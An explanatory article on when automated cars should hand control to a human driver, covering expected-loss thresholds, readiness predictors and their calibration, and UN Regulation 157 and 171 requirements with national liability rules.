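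The same arithmetic applies to a car that works with probabilities. If it assigns a 95% probability to each of three conditions, and the uncertainties are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 86%. The car can then compare that 86% with the level required for a handover, instead of ruling out the handover because one reading fell just short of its threshold.

### A threshold that depends on the fallback plan

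How sure the car should be depends on what it would do otherwise. Let p be the probability that the takeover succeeds, L the loss if it fails and F the loss from using the fallback plan. If a successful takeover costs nothing, then:

expected loss from handing over = (1 − p) × L

expected loss from the fallback plan = F

The car should hand over when the first of these is smaller, so that (1 − p) × L < F. Rearranging gives the rule:

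hand over if p > 1 − F/L

The values below are illustrative, with the loss from a failed takeover set at 100. Only the ratio of F to L affects the result.

| Fallback plan | F | Threshold for p | What to do with a driver whose p is 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park on a clear hard shoulder | 5 | 0.95 | Park |
| Stop in a lane with moving traffic | 30 | 0.70 | Hand over |

A driver in the same state can be ready enough to take over on one road but not on another. A fixed yes-or-no check cannot account for this unless its designer writes a separate version for each kind of road.

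The loss from a failed takeover also varies. A driver who steers badly on an empty, straight road may have room to recover. If that reduced L to 40, parking would be better only when p is below 0.875.

The less harmful option under the rule may still be a bad one. In the second row of the table, the car would hand over to a driver with a 29% chance of failing. If a manufacturer's cars often do this, improving the fallback plan would help more than refining the estimate of p. F should be an average that includes the times when the fallback plan goes wrong.

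Opportunity can stay a yes-or-no condition under this rule. A person in the back seat cannot take over successfully, so p is zero and the car should not hand over control if a failed takeover would be worse than the fallback plan. Estimating how alert that person is would not change the decision.

### When is it worth waiting?

As a third option, the car can often keep driving while the driver gets ready. For the driver whose p is 0.86, on a road with a clear shoulder, handing over at once has an expected loss of 14, and parking has a loss of 5. If ten more seconds of watching the road would raise her p to 0.97, the expected loss from a later takeover would be only 3. Waiting is then the best choice if the delay itself adds less than 2 to the expected loss.

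Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) apply similar reasoning to explanations in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*. An operator who understands why a system made a decision may act more effectively, but explaining it delays the action. They use probabilities to determine when an explanation improves the overall result. Their example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic to make it unavailable.

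For a car that is going to hand over in any case, an explanation is worthwhile if:

rise in p × L > cost of the delay

With L at 100, an explanation that raises p by three percentage points is worth giving if the delay does less than 3 units of harm. Telling a driver that the left lane is closed ahead would easily meet this test in a planned takeover, where a few seconds' delay does almost no harm. In an emergency, the same sentence could use up the time she needs to brake. The gain is smaller if she may not listen, which Li and colleagues account for in their later method for advance notices. If half of all drivers ignore the message, the average rise in p is halved.

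### Predictors that learn from examples

All of this requires an estimate of p. A learned predictor estimates p from recorded examples, each pairing measurements of a person with a label, such as how ready the person was or how well the takeover went. The meaning of the predictor's output depends on that label.

For *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018), Deo and Trivedi recorded drivers in a conditionally automated car on Californian freeways. Several observers watched the recordings and rated how ready each driver was to take over. Deo and Trivedi turned the ratings into an Observable Readiness Index and trained a neural network to estimate it from the driver's gaze, hands, posture and feet. The estimates were off by an average of 0.449 points on a five-point scale.

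The observers gave highly consistent ratings, but they judged how ready the drivers looked, not how they then drove. Many of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so observers might well have given them high scores. A score of four out of five also does not mean an 80% chance of success, so a car could not compare the index with the threshold until somebody had measured how often drivers with each score succeed.

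The DeepTake model, which predicted takeover intention with 96% accuracy, learned from what drivers did. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020), in *DeepTake*, put 20 people aged 18 to 30 in a simple driving simulator and used the data from 17. The participants talked, used their phones, read or solved arithmetic problems while the car drove itself. The model's inputs came from the ten seconds before each takeover request:

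- eye movements, from eye-tracking glasses
- heart rate and skin conductance, from a wearable device
- the participant's gender, workload and stress, from questionnaires
- the type of task the participant was doing
- the car's speed, position, steering and pedals

Three versions of the network predicted takeover intention, time and quality. Intention was whether the driver pressed two buttons on the wheel before the car reached the hazard. Takeover time was low (under 2.6 seconds), medium or high (over 6.1 seconds). Quality was high if the car moved over by about one lane to avoid the obstacle, medium if it moved further, and low if it stayed in its lane. Accuracy was 93% for takeover time and 83% for quality.

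Pakdamanian and colleagues describe their data as about two million observations, but these come from only 765 events, 45 for each participant. In 40% of the events the alarm was false, and in another 20% the car gave no alarm. This complicates the labels, because a driver who ignores a false alarm because she sees that the road is clear counts as not intending to take over, although she may be ready to. If the researchers scored takeover quality the same way for false alarms, a driver who sensibly stayed in her lane would have received the lowest grade.

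Other researchers have chosen different labels. Pakdamanian and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Braunagel and colleagues and a 2020 system by Du and colleagues. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* (2024) reports that the Braunagel system was tested on 81 people in a simulator.

| Predictor | Where the label came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
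| Braunagel and colleagues | How the car moved after the takeover | 79% accuracy, two classes |
| Deo and Trivedi | Observers' ratings | Average error of 0.449 on a five-point scale |
| Du and colleagues | Drivers' ratings of their own takeovers | 70% accuracy, two classes |
| Pakdamanian and colleagues | Button presses and sideways movement | 96%, 93% and 83% accuracy |

These results do not show which system is best, because each system predicts something different. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* describes the lack of an objective ground truth for readiness as an unsolved problem. For a takeover decision, the most useful label would be whether the driver avoided a collision or near miss, but these events are rare and most of the studies are small.

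Overall accuracy can also hide how poorly a model identifies the drivers who would fail. The best model in *Highly automated driving* that used only tests of people's abilities correctly classified 70.8% of takeovers, including 79.4% of the successes but only 60.4% of the failures. If 100 out of 1,000 drivers were going to fail, this model would flag about 60 of them, along with about 185 drivers who would have succeeded. The success rate among the drivers it passed would rise from 90% to about 95%, but there would be many unnecessary stops.

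### What newer predictors add

Some recent work suggests that a predictor should use information about the road as well as the driver. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene ahead, while doing no other task, having a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the task did. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians, and faster and steadier for crash scenes. But neither task required people to look away from the road, so the experiment does not show that the hazard would also matter more than reading a book.

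A model can also seem to predict a takeover when it has only detected one that has already begun. *BATON* (2026), a set of tests built on recordings of everyday driving, tests detection and anticipation separately. In the detection test, the model can use the driver's steering and pedal inputs, which may include the start of the takeover. In the anticipation test, it can use only the road, the driver's state and the car's motion before the driver acts. The main version tests models on drivers who were not in the training data, which is a fairer test of how a model would perform in a newly sold car. The tests cover whether drivers will take control, but not whether they will do it well.

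The first seconds after a takeover are particularly hard to predict. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) argues that the driver's mental state changes quickly in the first three seconds, often in ways that do not appear in a model's training data. Most models are also fixed after training, so they cannot adjust when a driver responds in an unusual way.

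Small samples make this worse. *ViE-Take* found only three public datasets on takeover performance. One compiles 129 records from earlier studies, and the other two contain data from 28 and 20 people in simulators. Missing data shrink such samples further. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 people for a model that predicts reaction time from eye movements, but could analyse only 27. A car on the road can't exclude drivers whose data are unusable, so it needs some way to handle them.

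Larger models do not necessarily solve these problems. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu et al., 2026) compares a compact model trained on camera images and bodily signals with a large vision-language model, which uses a language model to interpret images. The large model was slower and not consistently better, so the system runs the compact model all the time and keeps the large one as an optional second opinion.

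A single number for readiness also leaves out information the car needs. *Driver-WM* (2026) points out that, of two drivers with the same predicted takeover time, one may take over smoothly while the other hesitates or steers too hard. It instead predicts how the driver's posture, hands and attention will change, given what is happening outside the car. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) adds that looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car develop at different rates.

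A car also cannot match its prompt to the problem if it has only a combined probability, such as p = 0.6. It should estimate opportunity, willingness and capability separately and combine the estimates only for the final decision.

### Can the car trust the number?

The threshold rule works only if the predictor is calibrated. For example, about 90% of the takeovers it rates as 90% likely to succeed should succeed.

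Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 drivers a 0.97 probability of taking over successfully, but only 90 do. With a threshold of 0.95, the car would hand over to all of them, at an average loss of 10, compared with 5 for parking. The predictor's accuracy would still be 90%, because it predicted success for all 100 drivers and was right about 90. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, would not reveal the predictor's overconfidence either, because it measures only how well the predictor ranks successes above failures.

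Pakdamanian and colleagues report both of these measures, along with F1 scores and tables of which classes the model confused, but none of these results tests calibration. The network's outputs for the different classes add up to one, as probabilities do. However, the researchers balanced the training data by creating artificial examples of the rarer outcomes. This can help a model recognise rare failures, but it makes them seem more common than they are, so the probabilities will be inaccurate unless somebody corrects them.

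Correcting probability forecasts has worked in other kinds of autonomous system. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tested predictors of whether simulated cars and other systems steered by camera images would stay safe. Before correction, forecasts above 0.5 were typically too confident. Adjusting them to match observed results reduced the error consistently, even for forecasts well into the future. Overconfidence in high forecasts is especially dangerous for takeovers because the threshold lies in that range. However, the tests involved machines in repeatable conditions, and people vary more.

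Checking calibration takes a lot of data. Pakdamanian and colleagues set aside 15% of their data for the final test, or about 115 events. Even if the model had given each event a p of 0.95, the observed success rate could easily have been off by four percentage points in either direction by chance. That is too imprecise to tell whether a driver is above or below a threshold of 0.95.

Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, propose a use for predicted takeover time that requires less precision. If the predicted time is longer than the warning the car could give, the car would advise the driver to get less involved in her other task. A wrong prediction would cause a needless reminder or a missed one, and the car could still run its full check before handing over control.

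### One operator, several vehicles

A remote operator may cover several driverless cars or drones at once, which makes it harder to give a yes-or-no answer about opportunity. The operator must be at the desk and free to help, and the link must carry video from the vehicle and commands back to it. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres during a half-second delay.

Workload determines how often the operator is free. Suppose an operator covers ten vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help every two hours. That comes to 15 minutes of work an hour, so if requests arrive at random, about one in four will arrive while the operator is busy. With 20 vehicles, about half will. Requests may also cluster, because a storm or a flooded road can stop several vehicles at once, and the operator is least likely to be free at such times.

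The energy plant model would count an operator with no assigned job as free, even if the operator was watching six video feeds. A more realistic model would treat having an assigned job as a yes-or-no condition and have any other workload reduce the probability of success.

The link should be treated similarly, because a connection test shows only that it works now. If the link drops at random once an hour on average, the chance of losing it during a three-minute job is about 5%. That would reduce an operator's chance of success, p, from 0.80 to 0.76.

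When two vehicles need help at once, the threshold rule can also show which should come first. The benefit of the operator's help is the loss it avoids:

benefit = F − (1 − p) × L

Suppose p is 0.9 and L is 100 for both vehicles. A delivery van that can pull over but would block a cycle lane has an F of 12, so the gain from helping it is 2. A drone with a low battery over a busy street has an F of 30, so the gain from helping it is 20. The operator should help the drone first, even if the van's request came earlier.

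*Human–machine Teaming with Small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (2024) is about people who work with emergency-response drones. MAPE-K is a standard design for autonomous software that monitors its surroundings, analyses them, plans a response and carries it out, using shared knowledge. The paper adds models of human-drone interaction to each of these stages, partly because people and drones work at different speeds. A drone may revise its plan several times while the operator is still reading its first message, so the operator could approve a plan the drone has already dropped.

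In an earlier version, *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), the machines remain fully autonomous while working with people as partners. The operator might then make a single decision, such as whether a shape in the water is a person, and never fly the drone. The readiness check should match that smaller task. An operator with a slow link could be a poor choice to steer a drone through trees but still able to identify someone in a photograph.

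A drone's fallback plan, like a car's, must work without the person, but it must also work without the link. The plan's F rises while the drone waits, because hovering drains the battery. A drone should therefore request help while it still has enough power to land safely by itself.

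## What do vehicle rules require a car to check?

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations require carmakers to get official approval for each type of car. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, sets the rules for Level 3 motorway driving. It applies only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

The current version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in the original. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises four later supplements in *UN R157* (2022). They cover topics such as lane changes, data records and electromagnetic interference. None of the summaries mentions a change to the tests of the driver.

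### Present, available and attentive

Regulation 157 requires the car to test whether the driver is present, available and attentive. The driver fails the presence test if she is out of her seat for more than a second or unfastens her seat belt, and the car must then issue a takeover request.

Availability means roughly that the driver is awake and in a position to respond. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. These signs can include blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver operates. If the car detects fewer than two, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a takeover request.

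A driver watching a film still blinks and shifts in her seat, so she passes this test. That is the right result at Level 3, where she is allowed to look away from the road.

When the driver takes control, the car can count her as attentive if it confirms any one of three things: she is looking mainly at the road ahead, she is looking at the mirrors, or her head movements are directed mainly towards driving. Accepting mirror checks improves on Ford's monitor, which accepts only looking at the windscreen. But accepting head movement alone could pass a driver who faces the road while looking at a phone. The regulation also sets no minimum time for looking at the road. Each manufacturer chooses its own specification and has to justify it to the engineers who assess the car.

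The 30-second window makes the availability test slow to detect a sudden illness. Suppose a driver faints just after she has blinked and moved her head. If the manufacturer uses all the time the regulation allows, the sequence is:

30 seconds until she counts as unavailable + 15 seconds of warning + 10 seconds of takeover request = 55 seconds

The car begins its emergency stop only then, and at 130 km/h it has travelled about two kilometres by that point. The automation is still driving during the delay, so the delay is less dangerous than it would be in a Level 2 car. It becomes serious if the automation reaches its limits in the same minute. A manufacturer may use a shorter window, and a camera that detects closed eyes would justify one.

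### From the takeover request to a standstill

A takeover request starts a sequence with fixed time limits. If the driver never responds, the sequence ends with a minimum risk manoeuvre, the UN's term for the automatic stop.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other entertainment on its own screens. It keeps driving and may slow down. |
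| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes a vibration or similar physical signal, unless it is stationary. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights and a more urgent warning. It normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². |
| 13 seconds at the earliest, in most cases | Changes lane towards a safer place to stop, if it can. |
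| Standstill | Switches the automation off and leaves the hazard lights on. It does not move again until somebody drives it manually. |

Shutting off the car's own screens removes one reason to delay, but it has no effect on a film playing on the driver's phone.

Gil and colleagues give the driver at most ten seconds, whereas under Regulation 157 the car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, unless there is a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the car is braking, so a driver who is slow to get ready has more time to confirm. Under the regulation, the car also notifies the driver before checking her attention, which it did not do in Gil and colleagues' original design.

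For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least about 525 metres before the exit, and earlier for gentler braking.

An unexpected obstacle leaves much less time. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds. A driver who is reading could not take over safely in that time, so Regulation 157 instead requires the car itself to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. In the Volvo experiments, by contrast, the car ignored an obstacle and the driver had to deal with it.

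### When does grabbing the wheel count?

A driver who jerks the wheel may have seen a danger that the car did not detect, or may have knocked the wheel while reaching for a bag. The United Nations text deals with this by separating an override from a deactivation. An override gives the driver's input priority over the automation but leaves the automation on, while a deactivation switches it off and leaves the driver in control.

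There are four ordinary ways to deactivate the system, and they ask for different evidence that the driver is ready.

| How the driver switches the automation off | Must she have hold of the wheel? | Must she be attentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Using the off switch | Yes, or the switch can be on the wheel | No |
| Steering against the automation | Yes | Not strictly, but attention affects how much force she needs |
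| Braking or accelerating | Yes | No |
| Taking hold of the wheel after a takeover request | Yes | Yes |

Only the last method requires the driver to be paying attention. A driver who is still reading a message could take control of the car by pressing a switch on the wheel. The switch must guard against accidental presses, for example by requiring a double press, but a deliberate press shows only that she wants to drive. Manufacturers could make the car keep control until she looks up, but the regulation would probably have to change first, because it requires the off switch to work.

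The manufacturer sets the force and duration of steering input needed to override the system, and this threshold must vary with whether the driver is attentive. The sensible design is to let a driver who is watching the road override with a light movement and to require a stronger one from a driver who is not. An alert driver could then swerve around debris, and a sleeping driver's knee bumping the wheel would be unlikely to steer the car.

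If the driver kicks the brake pedal by accident, the car issues a takeover request. The car may slow down, but the automation stays on unless the driver is also holding the wheel. This handles an ambiguous input well, because the request lets the driver show whether she wants control before the automation switches off.

The hardest case is a driver whose steering seems likely to cause a crash. If the car detects an imminent collision risk due to her input, it may weaken or suppress that input. This would protect a driver who starts to pull out in front of a lorry. But suppose the car has detected another vehicle beside her and missed a ladder in her lane. If she swerves to avoid the ladder, the car detects only the danger she is creating, so it may block the swerve and hit the ladder. Suppression is safest when the car's sensors are better than the driver's eyes, but a driver may grab the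 wheel in alarm because she has seen something the sensors missed.

The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time", which conflicts with the car's power to suppress the driver's input. In May 2026, the UK proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). That would not fully remove the inconsistency, because the car may also delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre.

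After the system is deactivated, the car must not switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed for the driver, who must therefore be ready to drive manually, not just supervise. Emergency braking and similar safety systems stay on, and the car may reduce steering support gradually.

### What the tests leave out

Regulation 157 does not use the terms opportunity, willingness and capability, so matching its tests to them is a matter of interpretation.

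| Test | Closest condition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the seat, belt fastened, suitable position | Opportunity | An unlicensed person in the driver's seat |
| Two signs of availability in 30 seconds | Capability | Alcohol, some illnesses and the confusion that follows sleep |
| Taking hold of the wheel | Opportunity, with some evidence of willingness | A reflex response to the alarm |
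| Looking at the road or mirrors | Attention | A driver who looks but does not understand |

Availability could also count as opportunity in Cámara and colleagues' sense, but being awake has more to do with a person's capability than with her circumstances.

The required checks are weakest on capability. A drunk driver blinks, moves and can hold the wheel, so she could pass every test. So could a driver who woke up five seconds ago and still has sleep inertia. The regulation requires the manufacturer to guard against foreseeable misuse, and an approval authority could count drunkenness as such misuse, but none of the listed signs would reliably detect it.

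The rules don't require a separate test of willingness either. As in Gil and colleagues' design, the driver has no way to decline a request to take over, so the car has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop.

### A car that refuses must be able to stop

A car can safely withhold control from the driver only if it has an alternative to handing over. Regulation 157 is stricter on this point than the SAE definition of Level 3, because it requires every approved car to stop itself if the driver does not respond.

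The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be on a hard shoulder, in a refuge area or in its own lane. To be approved for speeds above 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lane during this manoeuvre. A car approved only for lower speeds can stop in its lane. Even a car that can change lane might be unable to do so in heavy traffic, so a stop that meets every requirement can still leave somebody stationary in a motorway lane.

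Once the car has stopped, the automation switches off, and the person in the driver's seat can drive away without passing an attention test. This is a weakness if the car stopped because she was ill or asleep. But a strict check could also do harm, because she may need to move quickly out of a lane with moving traffic.

Being able to stop safely also costs money. According to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot has backups for its steering, brakes, power supply and some of its sensors, so one fault does not leave the car out of control. A Level 2 car can omit much of this because its driver is supposed to be the backup.

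In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved a broader regulation covering automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notice, dated no earlier than 28 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. A proposed supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new rules.

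According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety case (a documented argument that the car is safe enough) and on monitoring cars in use than on fixed tests. This could help with takeovers, since a manufacturer could justify a longer warning for a driver who has been asleep. It also makes cars harder to compare, because each may use different limits and evidence.

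GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal on automated driving that would have the car reduce its control gradually during a takeover and take full control back if the person is not driving safely. The car would also end the takeover if the person is not suitably engaged when the time runs out. This is the most direct way to measure capability, because the car would observe the person's driving while it could still step in. However, the ladder problem would remain, because the car would have to tell bad driving from a sudden swerve around something it had not detected.

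### Cars whose driver must stay engaged

*UN Regulation No. 171* covers driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for Level 2 systems. These systems assist the driver but never replace her, so she remains responsible. The car therefore has to monitor her throughout the journey.

S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that Regulation 171 allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the car starts itself, as long as the car constantly monitors the driver. The regulation describes hands-free driving as withholding the request to put hands on the wheel.

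GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposed second series of amendments that would go further, letting the car start manoeuvres on roads other than motorways, including while it is withholding hands-on requests. In return, cars would need better detection of disengaged drivers, and manufacturers would have to report safety-critical events. A UN working party sent the proposal to a vote in June 2026. Amendments to this regulation also wait six months for objections, as a United Nations notice (2025) shows for an earlier set, so the proposal is unlikely to take effect before the end of 2026 even if the vote succeeds.

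Norway's representative welcomed the improved monitoring but objected that the new freedoms might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments answered that each series of amendments adds new uses rather than correcting safety faults. This explains why the rules keep changing, but it isn't evidence that the changes are safe. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, calls the technology "risky" in the headline of its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

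The Volvo experiments support Norway's objection, because many of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A car that changes lanes and handles junctions by itself gives its driver more reason to expect this, and better gaze monitoring would not correct that expectation.

Countries also disagree about which roads should qualify. Draft changes to the earlier versions would introduce "highway-like roads", where the car could refrain from asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. China's expert objected that the category did not fit the country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what the safety benefit would be, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

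### Distraction warnings and safety ratings

A separate EU rule requires cars, whether or not they can steer themselves, to have a system that detects when the driver looks away from the road for too long and warns them. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation based on the EU rule, by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) changed how the EU requirement applies to cars made in small numbers and to special-purpose vehicles.

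The rule requires the car to warn a distracted driver, which is different from checking whether a driver is ready before giving her control. The warning would be most useful just after a takeover, when a driver who confirmed it out of habit might go back to her phone.

Euro NCAP's protocol goes further, but it is part of a consumer rating that ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes as voluntary. A carmaker that ignores the protocol loses points but can still legally sell the car. From 2026, a car must continuously track the driver's eyes and head to earn the highest ratings, according to Euro NCAP. Euro NCAP's draft protocol, *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), gave driver monitoring 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement, so manufacturers had a strong reason to fit it.

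Euro NCAP's protocol *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026) also covers drivers whom a gaze limit would miss. It defines sleep as more than a few seconds of unconsciousness due to fatigue, and an unresponsive driver as one who stops responding, probably because of sudden sickness or extreme fatigue. If the car classes a driver as impaired, it can warn her or switch to a "high sensitivity mode", in which its safety systems warn or intervene earlier.

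This mode suits a person who is already driving. The car cannot disqualify her mid-journey, but it can brake sooner if she is slow to react. In a Level 3 car, the same measurement could be more useful before the takeover, because the car could keep control and stop. A good Euro NCAP score would not show that a car does this. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* describes a separate grade for systems that help the driver rather than replace her.

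### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

The United States and China do not belong to the agreement behind Regulations 157 and 171, so these rules do not bind carmakers there.

According to S&P Global, the US never formally prohibited hands-free driving, which let companies such as Tesla sell it while leaving the driver liable. Level 3 was much more restricted. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only on certain roads in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Two cars sold in the US may therefore check the driver very differently even if they steer equally well.

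The US may move closer to the UN's approach to automated driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes a parallel global technical regulation for countries outside the older agreement. This regulation also requires a safety case rather than a single performance figure. But such a regulation does not apply to cars until a country writes it into its own rules.

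Mainland China is stricter and prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3, according to S&P Global. China's representative told the UN working party that the country was drafting a national standard on driver assistance while following the changes to Regulation 171. A ban on hands-free driving makes it easier to check whether a driver can steer immediately, but at Level 3 it removes much of the benefit of letting the driver do something else.

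The United Kingdom applies the UN regulations and helps amend them. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also creates a legal role for a person who is in the driving seat but not driving. The government had planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### Who is responsible if nobody answers?

Regulation 157 specifies what the car must do when the driver does not respond to a takeover request, but it leaves the rules on driver behaviour to each country. National laws can give the driver duties even while the automation is on, so S&P Global's summary that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above is too simple.

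Germany's Road Traffic Act treats the person who switches on the automation as the driver, even while the car steers itself. She may turn her attention away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to respond. She must take over without delay if the car signals her to, or if it is obvious that the automation can no longer handle the driving. A driver who ignores a takeover request breaks this duty, but the car must still stop itself. If it fails to stop properly, the manufacturer may also be at fault.

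Under the UK's 2024 Act, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. That protection ends when the period allowed by a takeover request runs out. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay compensation first when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

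A rule based on time is clear but harsh on a driver who could not respond. A driver having a stroke and a driver enjoying a film both fail to respond, and a court would need evidence to distinguish them.

Regulation 157 requires a recorder that could provide some of it. The recorder must store when the automation was on, when and why the car issued a takeover request, how the driver switched the automation off, and whether the car suppressed her steering or began a minimum risk manoeuvre. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to within a second.

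The required entries do not include where the driver was looking. An investigator could learn that the driver took control nine seconds after the request, but not whether the car had good evidence that she was attentive. The listed causes of deactivation also omit taking hold of the wheel in response to a request, which is the only method that requires attention. Manufacturers can record more than the minimum, and it would be in their interest if they expect to defend a decision to hand over.

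### Level 3 cars on sale

Few new cars now need the Regulation 157 check. Auto.cz reports that BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 until the middle of 2026 and has dropped it from the updated 7 Series. The system worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said that too few customers wanted it and that not all of them would pay for the extra sensors and safety equipment.

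Mercedes-Benz met the international requirements in December 2021 and began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The German version later reached 95 km/h. The updated S-Class and EQS do not have Drive Pilot. S&P Global reports that Stellantis shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025.

In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for trial use on designated roads, but not yet for general sale.

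The legal limit of 130 km/h therefore had little effect on what people could buy. One obstacle was national law, since S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as examples of countries that had adopted the higher-speed rules. Another was usefulness, since BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant also allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, although the driver has to watch the road. For now, most buyers of advanced systems will get Level 2's continuous monitoring rather than a Level 3 takeover check.

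Reports differ about whether Mercedes-Benz will return to Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* describes a plan to skip it and go straight to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz reports that the company is still working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, and its head of driver assistance confirmed in June that it had not given up. The company has not announced a date.
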